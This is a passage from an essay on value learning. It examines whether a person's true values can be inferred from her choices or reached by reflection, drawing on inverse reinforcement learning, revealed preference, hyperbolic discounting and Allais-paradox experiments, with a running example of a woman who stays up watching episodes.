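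The order in which she learns things may also matter. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but reliably turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about it may think of it as brainwashing, though she knows that if she read it she would think it had opened her eyes. It is unclear whether her ideal reflection should include the novel. A rule excluding any influence that would have worked whatever its message would not exclude the novel, which works because of its content, and it would exclude many ordinary attachments, since people usually become fond of whichever town they grow up in.

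A person's present opinions about how to reflect may not settle which method to use, because they too may conflict or change with her mood. Relying on them also puts them beyond criticism. If Mara trusts a method of reflection until she finds that it would have her stop caring about her sister, she might reasonably conclude that something is wrong with the method. Some people also prefer methods that would keep them ignorant for ever.

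If we appeal instead to the procedure she *would* choose after ideal reflection, we have to say which ideal reflection we mean. Requiring a procedure to approve of itself is too weak a test, because someone brainwashed into loving paperclips may well look back on the brainwashing as enlightenment. Adding more checks doesn't help much either. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with another ten checking each step, but it's unclear why he shouldn't choose a hundred copies or a billion years.

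Carlsmith takes two replies seriously. The first is that all sensible procedures for reflection might produce much the same values, so the choice between them would hardly matter. The second is that they might produce different values but still agree on a good deal. He doubts that many of his possible improved selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can still say that these would be mistakes for him.

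Where procedures for ideal reflection disagree, Carlsmith thinks a person must partly choose what to value. A friend of Carlsmith's was upset by the thought that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that the friend can refuse to follow that self. What the friend would become under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he has to decide how to respond to it.

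This answer makes it hard to say how the friend could choose wrongly, because it lets him reject any improved self he dislikes. Yet the possibility of being wrong was the main reason for idealising. Carlsmith calls such choices infallible in a sense, but admits that he has no worked-out account of how they avoid being arbitrary. One reader replied that "infallible" is the wrong word because at some level the question of correctness no longer arises, and that it would be just as odd to call someone's taste in food infallible.

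But the choice need not be arbitrary in every respect. Another reader pointed out that people with firm convictions have something to lose by deferring to a procedure they poorly understand, while people who are very unsure mostly stand to gain. Mara could reasonably let almost any sensible procedure settle her views on bedtimes, but be much more careful about letting one change her love for her sister.

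### An illustration with two endpoints

Suppose Mara's sister is about to marry a man Mara distrusts, and asks what she thinks of him. Let x be the weight that Mara gives to loyalty over candour, from 0 (candour always wins) to 1 (loyalty always wins). The rule below is an invented illustration, not a finding about how people reflect. One round of reflection changes x to

f(x) = 3x² − 2x³.

One can think of a round as Mara considering three cases, each of which independently favours loyalty with probability x. The formula gives the probability that at least two of the three favour it, so each round strengthens whichever value was already slightly ahead.

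| Rounds of reflection | Weight on loyalty, starting at 0.45 | Weight on loyalty, starting at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.450 | 0.550 |
| 1 | 0.425 | 0.575 |
| 2 | 0.389 | 0.611 |
| 4 | 0.263 | 0.737 |
| 6 | 0.077 | 0.923 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

A round leaves x unchanged only if f(x) = x. Since f(x) − x = x(1 − x)(2x − 1), this happens at 0, ½ and 1. Near these points, each round multiplies a small disturbance by roughly the slope of f, which is 6x(1 − x). The slope is zero at 0 and 1, so a small disturbance there quickly dies away. At ½ it is 1.5, so a small disturbance grows by about half each round. Mara could stay at ½ only if she started exactly there and nothing ever moved her away from it.

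After eight rounds, the Mara who started at 0.45 thinks that candour should nearly always win, and the Mara who started at 0.55 thinks the opposite. Each would keep her view however much longer she reflected, and would drift back to it if a friend persuaded her to change it slightly. Both views are stable under reflection, so we can't tell from stability alone which is Mara's value.

We could define her value as wherever her actual starting point leads if that starting point were definite. But if x is 0.45 after a quarrel with her sister and 0.55 after a pleasant lunch, then her lifelong view of loyalty depends on which day she sat down to think, even though the standard is supposed to be independent of the moment.

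The outcome depends on the rule as well as the starting point. If each round instead moved x halfway towards ½, both Maras would end up giving loyalty and candour equal weight. Someone may prefer the first rule because they think reflection should produce a clear principle, or the second because they think it should balance competing claims. We cannot use the numbers to choose between the rules, and Mara could also reconsider her own preference for one of them.

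But reflection could still settle a lot. If every endpoint rules out lying to her sister for fun, Mara can be confident that she wouldn't come to approve of it, whichever rule she follows and whatever mood she starts in. Calling an attitude stable under reflection is therefore most informative when the attitude would survive every procedure she has reason to take seriously.

### Learning one's values from reward

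The example treats reflection as changing a person's values. Wentworth and his co-author David Lorell point out that people often talk as if they were *finding out* what they value, as when someone says they thought they wanted something until they tried it. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that people get this evidence about their values from reward signals, by which the brain marks experiences as good or bad.

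In their example, someone tries escamoles and likes them, so she raises her estimate of how much she values them. Then she learns that they are ant larvae and feels disgusted, so she lowers her estimate. Later she reflects that she would feel disgusted at putting any insect in her mouth, so the disgust tells her little about her values, and she raises her estimate part of the way back. She is reasoning like someone who sees a wet pavement and becomes less confident that it rained when she hears that the sprinklers were on.

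Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, compare values to an invented object in a computer-generated video. The object exists only in the video, but a viewer can still discover a scratch on it, because the pictures are easiest to summarise as views of one object. In their view, a person similarly has real values to the extent that one consistent valuation compactly summarises her reward signals. They accept that this is an empirical claim that could be false.

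They also use the comparison to distinguish learning about one's values from changing them. Someone who thought she valued power may realise that she is, and always would have been, too squeamish to gain it by trampling on others. This is like noticing a scratch that was there all along. Having a child may change her reward signals for years, which is more like a new object appearing on the screen. They compare a drug rush to half of the screen turning blue, which viewers would blame on the television.

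If this is right, reflection can be correct or mistaken, and Mara needn't simply choose between the procedures Carlsmith describes. But the drug example suggests that she still has to make some choices. Byrnes replied that some people say they love a drug, while others say it is hijacking their reward system. He thinks the difference is whether they like the thought of themselves pursuing it. If so, people already use their evaluations to decide which signals are faulty, and two people with similar signals could reach opposite conclusions about what they value.

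Wentworth accepts that the evidence may not settle every such disagreement. He compares values to the temperature of a gas, which remains very slightly uncertain in a statistical model even if one knows the speed of every particle. People who interpreted the same rewards differently would have started from different assumptions. The comparison doesn't show that the uncertainty about values would also be tiny, and people disagree sharply about whether a life of simulated bliss would be worth having.

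Byrnes (2023) has a more general doubt. *Valence & Normativity* describes someone in an armchair trying to work out what is right. She thinks about particular cases, about how to think, and about what sort of person she is, and each thought attracts or repels her. Some of these reactions conflict, and her desires change as she works through them. Byrnes sees no obvious reason why this should lead to any well-defined destination.

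He contrasts reflection on values with mathematics, where the axioms settle what follows from them however long the proofs take. When a person comes to like a new way of thinking, she changes the rules she reasons by next. Her conclusions may therefore depend on the path she takes, or she may keep cycling through positions that never quite satisfy her. He also expects people to reach different conclusions from one another, because drives such as compassion and the wish for admiration vary in strength. For these reasons he doubts that coherent extrapolated volition is well defined, and suspects that equally plausible versions of it would give importantly different results.

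Byrnes reports no experiment in which people reflected for a long time and reached different conclusions. When he put the question to Wentworth, Wentworth answered that he and Lorell claim only that people *reason* as though they had real values to discover. On that reading, Byrnes could accept their account of how people think about their values and still deny that there are real values to discover. Byrnes adds that someone who agreed with him would still have to decide what to do. She may want both justice for the oppressed and to sit down, and the lack of a final answer would give her no reason to put sitting down ahead of justice.

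## Why choices alone do not show what a person values

Suppose Mara does have a settled view about sleep, which an hour's honest thought would bring out. Someone who can only watch what she does still has to infer that view from her behaviour. Economists and AI researchers have different methods for doing this, but both methods depend on an assumption about how well people choose. Researchers in both fields usually assume that people come close to choosing what suits them best.

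### Revealed preference

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer choice that did not rely on guesses about what goes on in consumers' heads. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the first. An economist records what she could afford on each occasion and what she bought, checks that her choices never contradict each other, and puts the baskets in a single ranking. Economists call this ranking her *revealed preference*.

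Mara's choices fail the check, because she chose the episode on 21 evenings and bed on the other nine. An economist could reply that the evenings differed, since she may have had to get up early after some of them, or that people's choices are partly random. If they are partly random, her record most naturally suggests that she prefers the episode.

The economist Amartya Sen objected that an observer can't interpret a choice without knowing why the person made it. In one example, a dinner guest politely declines the last apple in a bowl, but takes one when there are two. She could have had an apple or nothing both times, so her choices are inconsistent, but she hasn't changed her mind about apples. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen also pointed out that people sometimes act from what he called commitment, doing what they think they ought to even though they expect to be worse off. If an economist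 defines preference as whatever ranking fits a person's choices, then getting what she prefers may not be good for her, and she may not think it worth having.

Unlike Sen's guest, who makes no mistake, Mara may be making one on most evenings. The AI researchers Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) say in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that revealed preference is often an acceptable approximation but that economists can take it too far. A person who fails to achieve a goal she could have achieved did not necessarily want to fail.

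### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, programmers give a system a reward function and the system learns behaviour that earns a high total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the first algorithms for it in 2000. The basic procedure has four steps.

1. Describe the situations a person can be in, what she can do in each, and where each action is likely to lead.
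2. Record her *policy*, which is what she does in each situation.
3. Assume that her policy earns her the greatest total reward over time, perhaps with later rewards counting for less.
4. Look for a reward function that would make her policy the best one.

The fourth step has too many answers. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Ng and Russell themselves showed that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A man who watches television every evening may get no reward from sleep and either 1 or 100 units from watching. He may also get no reward from anything, since every policy would then be equally good. Ng and Russell dealt with this by choosing the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out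 the function that gives no reward for anything, but it doesn't show that the chosen function is right.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling all the rewards doesn't change what the man should do. The observer can resolve other ambiguities by watching him in enough different environments, provided that he chooses optimally in all of them.

Economists ran into the same problem when they studied decisions that unfold over time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Hotz and Miller (1993) and Rust (1994) with showing that behaviour alone does not determine a person's rewards, beliefs and patience. An economist can deal with this by making assumptions about some of the three. For example, she can assume that a player who is serving wants only to win the game, and then work out his beliefs from how he serves. If her assumptions are wrong,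 her model can fit his behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong rewards, and it may then mispredict what he would do if circumstances changed. Some of these predictions, though, are the same whatever she assumes.

Nobody chooses perfectly, so most researchers now assume *Boltzmann rationality* instead of strict optimality. Under this model, a person is more likely to take an action the more total reward she can expect from it, but she sometimes takes a worse one by chance. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is that expected total reward. The higher β is, the more reliably she picks the better option, and at β = 0 she chooses at random.

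### Mara's evenings and mornings

With two options and β set to 1, this becomes the logistic choice model that economists also use. If d is how much more Mara values the episode than sleep, then

P(watch) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

She watched on 21 of 30 evenings, so the odds are 21 to 9, and d is the natural logarithm of 21/9, or 0.85. An observer who uses this model concludes that she values the episode more.

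The model allows only for random mistakes. These can never make Mara more likely to choose the worse option than the better one, because P(watch) falls below one half whenever d is negative. An observer using the model therefore mistakes any lapse that happens on most evenings for something she values. A rarer lapse still shifts the estimate. If Mara had given in on 12 evenings out of 30, the observer would have inferred only a mild preference for sleep (d = −0.41), however strongly she believed in going to bed.

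To allow for systematic mistakes, we can add a bias, b, which changes her chance of watching without changing what she values:

P(watch) = 1/(1 + e^(−(d + b))).

The record now fits both d = 0.85 with no bias and d = −1.39 with an evening pull of +2.23, because both add up to about 0.85. In the second account, Mara values sleep more than watching, but the hour and the cliffhanger together multiply the odds that she will watch by about nine. The 30 evenings give us no reason to prefer either account, and 3,000 wouldn't either.

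Choices made at different times can point to different preferences. Suppose that each morning Mara can set a lock that will turn off the television at a quarter to twelve, and that she can cancel it in the evening with a code. She sets it on 24 of 30 mornings but still watches on 21 evenings, so she must have cancelled it at least 15 times. If we treat setting the lock as a choice of sleep over the episode, the odds for sleep are 24 to 6, which gives log-odds of 1.39 for sleep, or −1.39 for watching.

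Two other accounts in the table fit this just as well as the second one does, though a friend would probably take it as strong support for the second. The totals come from unrounded figures.

| Account of Mara | Value difference for watching | Evening bias | Morning bias | Evening total | Morning total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She values sleep, and the episode tempts her at night | −1.39 | +2.23 | 0 | +0.85 | −1.39 |
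| She values the episode, and feels guilty in the morning | +0.85 | 0 | −2.23 | +0.85 | −1.39 |
| She values them equally, and is biased at both times | 0 | +0.85 | −1.39 | +0.85 | −1.39 |

The observer has two equations and three unknowns, so she can pick any value difference and find biases to match. She learns that Mara's inclination to watch is 2.23 higher in the evening than in the morning, but not which of the two is the distortion. Observing Mara at lunchtime would add a third equation, but also a third possible bias.

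The guilt account is plausible. Mara's midnight rule may come from her parents, and it may bother her at breakfast, when the memory of being tired is fresh, but not once she relaxes. If her preference for sleep held at breakfast, at lunch and on Sunday afternoons, it would depend little on the moment. But a person can have a preference that stable without endorsing it, as with the aversion to divorce in Watson's example.

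Deciding between the guilt and temptation accounts requires an assumption about which of Mara's states reflects her values. One could rely on the choice she makes nearest the event, or on the one she makes furthest from it. Stability under reflection is another such assumption, which relies on what she would endorse after reflection. It doesn't automatically favour her morning choices. If further thought would lead her to drop the midnight rule as her parents' fussiness, the guilt account is right, and if she would stand by the rule, the temptation account is right. The 60 recorded choices are the same in both cases. Watson might have expected this, since he doubted that behaviour would show the difference between valuing and wanting.

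### Any behaviour fits any values

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that Mara's case is typical. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, their term for a choice model, which turns her rewards into behaviour and includes all her biases. They suppose that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further watching would add nothing. Their first theorem is that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the rewards are.

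Whatever an AI does on the person's behalf, its conduct is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function that fits her behaviour. This follows from an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues.

A scientist faced with many theories that fit the data would normally choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate both. Three absurd pairs then turn out to be about as simple as any pair that fits. Applied to Mara, they look like this:

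| Pair | What Mara finds rewarding | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing | She follows a fixed script that takes no account of rewards |
| Greedy | At each moment, exactly what she does | She always takes the most rewarding action |
| Anti-greedy | At each moment, anything except what she does | She always takes the least rewarding action |

A planner and a reward function together determine what Mara does, and a short instruction is enough to work out her behaviour from them. So no such pair can be much simpler than a plain description of her behaviour. But each of the absurd pairs consists of that description plus another short instruction, such as "reward whatever she does", so each is almost as simple as a pair can be.

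The greedy pair is an extreme form of revealed preference, in which every choice shows what the person wants at that moment. On that account, Mara wants the lock at eight in the morning and wants to cancel it at midnight, and none of her choices has ever been a mistake.

Preferring the simpler account also doesn't separate a sensible account from its exact opposite. A person with certain goals and biases would behave identically to someone with the opposite goals and a planner that reverses everything, and the second person takes hardly any longer to describe. In Mara's case, a woman who values the episode 1.39 more than the alternative, but tends to choose what she values less, would also set the lock on 24 mornings. With the same evening pull, she would also watch on 21 evenings.

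One could invent a programming language in which the sensible account is very short, and the theorem would fail for that language. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, but nobody has a settled definition of these. One could also count running time, but they argue that the indifferent pair survives this change. If one instead required the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, they argue that other absurd pairs would survive, because one can divide the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

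Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible account is much more complex than the absurd ones. They offer some evidence, but nobody has proved it. A sensible account would have to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people changed their minds about which answer to a gambling puzzle was rational after hearing arguments. The conjecture is plausible, but even if it is false, an observer who goes by simplicity still has no reason to reject the opposite account.

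According to Armstrong and Mindermann, observers need *normative assumptions*. These are assumptions about what people are likely to want, or what counts as roughly rational, that nobody could learn from behaviour alone. People often agree when they judge each other's lapses, so they must already share some of these assumptions. The assumption that a person's values are what she would stand by on reflection is also normative. It may be a good assumption, but no record of choices could confirm it.

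The choice of assumption matters most when someone is trying to change what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then infer from the sales that people love the product. After the cult drugged Elsa into loving jazz, she bought concert tickets. An observer could explain the purchase by saying that her rewards now included jazz, or that the cult had overridden the rewards she had.

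Looking inside a person's mind might help us identify her values when her choices fit more than one explanation. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money and think her cards are better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confident manner, that his cards are better. Her call is consistent with both. If her mind were a program with labelled parts, we could check whether she had been estimating the cards or reading Bob. But the parts of a brain have no labels, so someone would first have to establish what each one represents.

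### Alice, Beth and the doughnut shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) was an earlier attempt to build one systematic weakness into the choice model. It starts with the example of a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit, and regrets smoking. A model could predict this person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

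The weakness they model is *hyperbolic discounting*. A reward that is d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full worth, where k measures impatience. With k = 1, $100 today is worth $100 to a person and $110 tomorrow is worth $55, so she takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth $3.20 to her today and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.40, so she prefers to wait for the larger sum. On day 30 the $100 is available immediately, so she switches and takes it.

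People with this weakness differ in whether they foresee it. In another example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and ends up eating doughnuts. She is *naive*, because she didn't foresee that the doughnuts would tempt her more when she was near them. Beth has similar tastes but is *sophisticated*. She foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

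Evans and colleagues wrote a program that models many possible people, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, impatience, foresight and amount of random error. It calculates which of them would probably have walked the observed route. In one test, a person ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the long way round. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts, and could explain the detour only as random error.

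Human judges saw the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 people rated explanations of Alice's or Beth's route after seeing two earlier walks that suggested she liked the café. The highest-rated explanations were that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it. In the second, 71 people who had not seen the earlier walks wrote their own explanations. They mentioned temptation less often than false beliefs, such as not knowing that a nearer shop was open, or a taste for one particular shop. The program's three most likely explanations were the same as theirs. In the third, 50 people judged the three walks that included two visits to the doughnut shop, and 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café.

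That last result is close to an even split, which falls within the reported margin of error of 7 points. It counts against the idea that people simply take the most frequent choice as the preferred one. But it is weak evidence that the inference is correct, because the judges had no more access to the walker's mind than the program did. Evans and colleagues themselves call for a standard other than human judgement.

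The program also breaks the tie by assuming that the walker prefers what she would choose if delay made no difference, so it treats the pull of nearby doughnuts as a distortion. Someone could instead describe Alice as loving doughnuts and setting out for the café from a vague sense of duty, which fades as she gets closer to what she really likes. Mara's morning guilt is the same kind of case. The program can't infer this description of Alice because it isn't among the possibilities the program compares. The program's assumption is reasonable for most temptations, and the judges apparently shared it to some extent, but it was not inferred from the walks.

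### When the choice model is slightly wrong

If a choice model is unavoidable, a roughly correct one may still not give roughly correct values. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives reasons for this doubt, using an example about a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, enjoying the benefits 30, and going home 0. The person discounts hyperbolically, so a reward one step away counts for a half and a reward two steps away for a third. When she is at home, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so it beats staying there. Once she is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she would rather go home.

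People with exactly the same rewards can act differently because they plan differently. A resolute person keeps to her first plan, so she buys a gym membership and exercises. A naive person buys it but then doesn't exercise. A sophisticated person foresees that she wouldn't exercise, so she doesn't buy it. An observer who assumed that the naive person had chosen optimally would have to conclude that she liked owning the membership itself.

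Suppose the observer knows exactly how she discounts, and has unlimited data. Skalse and Abate prove that he still can't work out which policy would be best for her if she discounted consistently, with each further step of delay reducing a reward by the same proportion. One can see why by altering the rewards in their example:

| | Original rewards | Altered rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 19 |
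| Exercising | −16 | −56 |
| Enjoying the benefits | 30 | 30 |
| Going home from the gym | 0 | −40 |
| Staying at home | 0 | 0 |
| *Hyperbolic discounter:* worth of buying and exercising, seen from the sofa | 1 | 1 |
| *Hyperbolic discounter:* exercising compared with leaving, seen at the gym | −1 | −1 |
| *Consistent discounter (0.9 per step):* worth of buying and exercising | 8.9 | −7.1 |

The altered rewards are 40 lower for everything she can do at the gym and 20 higher for buying the membership. On her sofa, the hyperbolic discounter counts a loss of 40 at the next step as 20, so the changes cancel and she behaves as before. They don't cancel for a consistent discounter, who should join the gym under the original rewards and stay at home under the altered ones. So if the observer wanted to advise her to do what she would choose without her impatience, he could not tell from her behaviour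 whether to recommend the gym.

These altered rewards are rather odd, and we might reasonably use common sense to reject the idea that someone hates being in a gym but loves paying for one. But that relies on an opinion about what people are like, which is again a normative assumption.

Errors in the choice model make things worse. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) observes that the standard models are wrong in most applications, so the important question is how much harm their errors do. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies alike. They show that if the observer is wrong about the person's discount rate, even very slightly, the inferred reward function may be more than 0.5 from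 the true one. The same is true if he is slightly wrong about where her actions lead. The reason is similar to the gym case. A reward of 9,000 now and a loss of 10,000 at the next step cancel exactly at a discount factor of 0.9, but leave a net loss of 100 at 0.91. Both amounts can be arbitrarily large, and the net loss grows with them.

Small errors in the record of behaviour can also do harm. If Mara valued the episode more than sleep by 0.01, she would watch on 50.25 per cent of evenings, and if she valued sleep more by 0.01, on 49.75 per cent. The rankings are opposite, but nobody could tell the two rates apart in practice. In this case, an adviser who got her ranking wrong would do her little harm, because she is so close to indifferent.

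An observer can misjudge β, the reliability of Mara's choices, by any amount and still rank her policies correctly. Doubling β halves the estimated value difference, from 0.85 to 0.42, and the episode still ranks higher. But random unreliability is not the explanation her friends had in mind.

Skalse and Abate's results concern the worst case, so they don't show that inferences about real people usually go badly wrong. An observer who could rule out strange reward functions in advance might do much better, as long as the true one was not among those ruled out. Systematic error can even help an observer who understands it. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), earlier research found that modelling people's irrationality can make their rewards easier to infer than if they were perfectly rational. Beth's detour illustrates how this could happen, because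 she would not walk so far round a shop that didn't tempt her.

Observers can also intervene instead of only watching. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) considers a fixed distortion of the information a person learns from, under which a biased person in one environment and an unbiased person in another can behave identically forever. If the bias is instead a tendency to interpret new evidence as support for existing beliefs, an experimenter can tell the biased person from the unbiased one by removing the rewards for a while. With the fixed distortion, even this kind of intervention sometimes fails. So whether an experiment would help depends on the kind of bias, which the observer may not know in advance.

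### Preferences without reasons

Even an observer with the right model of how a person chooses may not learn why she wants what she chooses. De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that inverse reinforcement learning recovers people's preferences but not the rewards and reasons that produced them. In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination, and an algorithm may infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding. She actually values the vaccination only because she cares about not having the flu and thinks the vaccination makes it less likely.

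The value of the vaccination to her depends on how much it lowers her risk of flu. Suppose, with invented numbers, that having the flu is worth −100 to her and not having it is worth 0. She estimates her risk at 10 per cent without the vaccination and 4 per cent with it, so the vaccination is worth −4 − (−10) = 6. If she learned that she was already immune, it would be worth nothing to her and she would stay at home. An algorithm that had assigned a reward of 6 to the vaccination itself would still predict that she would go to the clinic.

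An observer who considers a person's reasons can also infer wants that the person has never acted on. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten other things he surely cares about. Most of what people care about never shows up in their choices, so an AI that could not reason this way would know little about them.

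People often criticise a want by pointing out that it doesn't serve its purpose. If Mara wants to be rested only to do well at work, a friend can point out that she has the week off. But the chain of reasons has to stop somewhere, and it may stop at something the person doesn't endorse. A smoker buys cigarettes because he wants to smoke, and he may want to smoke for no further reason. De Font-Reaulx says that readers may substitute "desire" or "preference" for his word "value", so his structure shows which wants depend on which others, but not which are values in the sense used here. He leaves open whether an AI should help someone smoke if that person smokes only because he falsely believes it is harmless.

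Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a different method to make inferred values easier to interpret. They start with a list of named values for a particular setting, then use behaviour to learn what each value means there and how much weight each agent gives it. They tried the method on simulated firefighters and simulated drivers choosing routes. It applies to agents who act mainly on their values, and it is unclear whether Mara does so at midnight.

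### Someone who is still learning

People also choose badly because they don't yet know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film service whose new user tries several genres before settling on thrillers. Her early choices are poor evidence of her tastes, and the service has to allow for this while she is still learning what she likes.

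They study an observer who sees what a learner does but not how rewarding she finds it, for two kinds of learner. The first has *no regret* in the technical sense that her average loss from not always taking the best action shrinks towards zero. The second estimates how rewarding each action is and makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on those estimates, which approach the truth over time. The table summarises what the observer can learn.

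| What the observer wants to know | No-regret learner | Boltzmann-rational learner |
|---|---|---|
| Which action is best for her | Guaranteed | Open |
| How often a noisy chooser with her rewards would take each action | No guarantee possible | Open |
| How rewarding each action is | No guarantee possible | Guaranteed |

The guarantees are about error that becomes small on average as observations accumulate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that suitable methods exist for the open cases.

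The observer can assume that the no-regret learner's latest action is her best one, since she ends up doing nearly as well as she could. But the observer can't learn more than that from her choices. Suppose she watches a thriller every time. She would do this whether she loves thrillers and hates everything else or enjoys all films equally, so a service that has run out of thrillers can't tell whether she would enjoy any other film.

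The Boltzmann-rational learner reveals more because she keeps making mistakes. She makes large mistakes less often than small ones, so the observer can infer each action's reward from how often she takes it. The estimate becomes reliable only after she has tried every action, and this takes longer if she takes some actions very rarely. To estimate the size of her rewards and not just their order, he must also know β.

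This improves on treating all of a person's choices alike when her tastes are fixed but she does not know them. It fits Daniel less well, because he goes to jazz concerts hoping to come to value jazz. There may be no fixed reward for jazz that his early choices to attend imperfectly reflect.

It doesn't help with Mara either. She knows what a late episode and a short night are like, so her 21 evenings are not mistakes of inexperience, and nothing suggests they will become rarer with practice. If she continues this way, the observer will count the episode on 70 per cent of evenings and sleep on 30 per cent, take the logarithm of the ratio, and get 0.85 again.

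## Experiments on which choices and values survive reflection

An observer could show Mara the tally and ask whether she wants to change anything. In *Questions in Decision Theory*, the economist Itzhak Gilboa defines behaviour as rational for a person if she does not wish to change it after someone has analysed it in front of her. Elsewhere he calls behaviour irrational for a person if the analysis makes her uneasy or embarrassed. The analysis must not include new facts. If Mara regrets staying up only because the episode turned out to be dull, her regret comes from a new fact, so her choice was not irrational in Gilboa's sense.

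Gilboa told Serious Science that he calls a choice *objectively* rational if he could convince any reasonable person that it was right, and *subjectively* rational if he could not convince the person who made it that it was wrong. Subjective rationality is close to stability under reflection but easier to achieve, because Gilboa accepts that a choice still counts as rational if someone persists in it because she did not understand the argument against it. The definition also does not specify when she should hear the argument. Mara, for example, would probably be embarrassed by the tally at breakfast but might not care about it at ten to twelve.

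### Four gambles

Most researchers who have held such conversations in a laboratory asked about gambles. Economists have precise rules, called *axioms*, for how one choice between gambles constrains another. The best-known dispute about them began in 1952, when the French economist Maurice Allais put a pair of problems to the American statistician Leonard Savage. In the usual version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the prizes are as follows.

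| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A over B, because A makes them certain of a million, but D over C, because both are unlikely to pay and D pays more if it wins. Savage's *sure-thing principle* rules out this combination. A and B pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D, so those tickets should not affect either choice. On the other 11 tickets, A is identical to C and B to D, so anyone who chooses A over B should also choose C over D.

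When Allais questioned him, Savage made choices that broke his own principle. After thinking it over, he reversed one of them and wrote, "I have corrected an error" (quoted in Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022, *When Choices Are Mistakes*). Allais thought Savage had made no error, because certainty is worth something and only A offers it.

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested this in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). They asked people to make choices of this kind, showed them an argument against their choices, and asked them to choose again. Afterwards, the most common pattern was still to break the principle. But there were only 29 subjects, and the choices were hypothetical.

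In a later version of the experiment, 147 people chose between gambles for real money. Those who had broken the principle read Savage's argument, and those who had obeyed it read Allais's.

| | Obeyed the principle afterwards | Broke it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed it at first (87 people) | 54 | 33 |
| Broke it at first (60 people) | 32 | 28 |

The number of people who broke the principle rose from 60 to 61, but 65 of the 147 people changed sides after considering the arguments. Only 28 broke it both times, so settled objections to it were much less common than the totals suggest.

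The arguments did affect how people broke the principle. Before reading them, about as many people made the pair of choices that Allais defended (A and D) as made the opposite pair (B and C). Afterwards, 50 people made Allais's choices and only 11 made the opposite ones, for which there is no well-known argument. People seem to have kept or adopted a violation more readily when they could see a reason for it.

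They may also have been obeying the experimenter. A related experiment gives some evidence against this, because people who read both arguments were just as likely to switch as people who read only the argument against their own choices. But nobody checked whether these people switched back the next week, and someone persuaded by one paragraph might change her mind again after reading a reply to it.

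### Rules that people had accepted for themselves

Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck wanted people to confront their own standards rather than an economist's argument. They tested 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. First, each person saw a series of rules and decided, for each one, whether to let it determine a choice for her or to choose for herself. Any of these decisions could determine her earnings, so she had a reason to accept only the rules she wanted to follow. She then chose between gambles in 33 problems. Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed her each case where her choices conflicted with a rule she had accepted. She could change the choices, give up the rule, do both, or change nothing.

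Six of the rules were standard axioms, and another six were the same axioms reversed, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, choose C over A". Nielsen and Rehbeck included the reversed axioms to find out how many people would accept any rule they were shown. On average, about 85 per cent accepted a standard axiom and about 10 per cent accepted a reversed one.

The table shows what people did about the conflicts. Some rows do not add up to 100 per cent because the figures are rounded and some people made changes that left them inconsistent.

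| Rule | What it requires | Conflicts | Changed the choices | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
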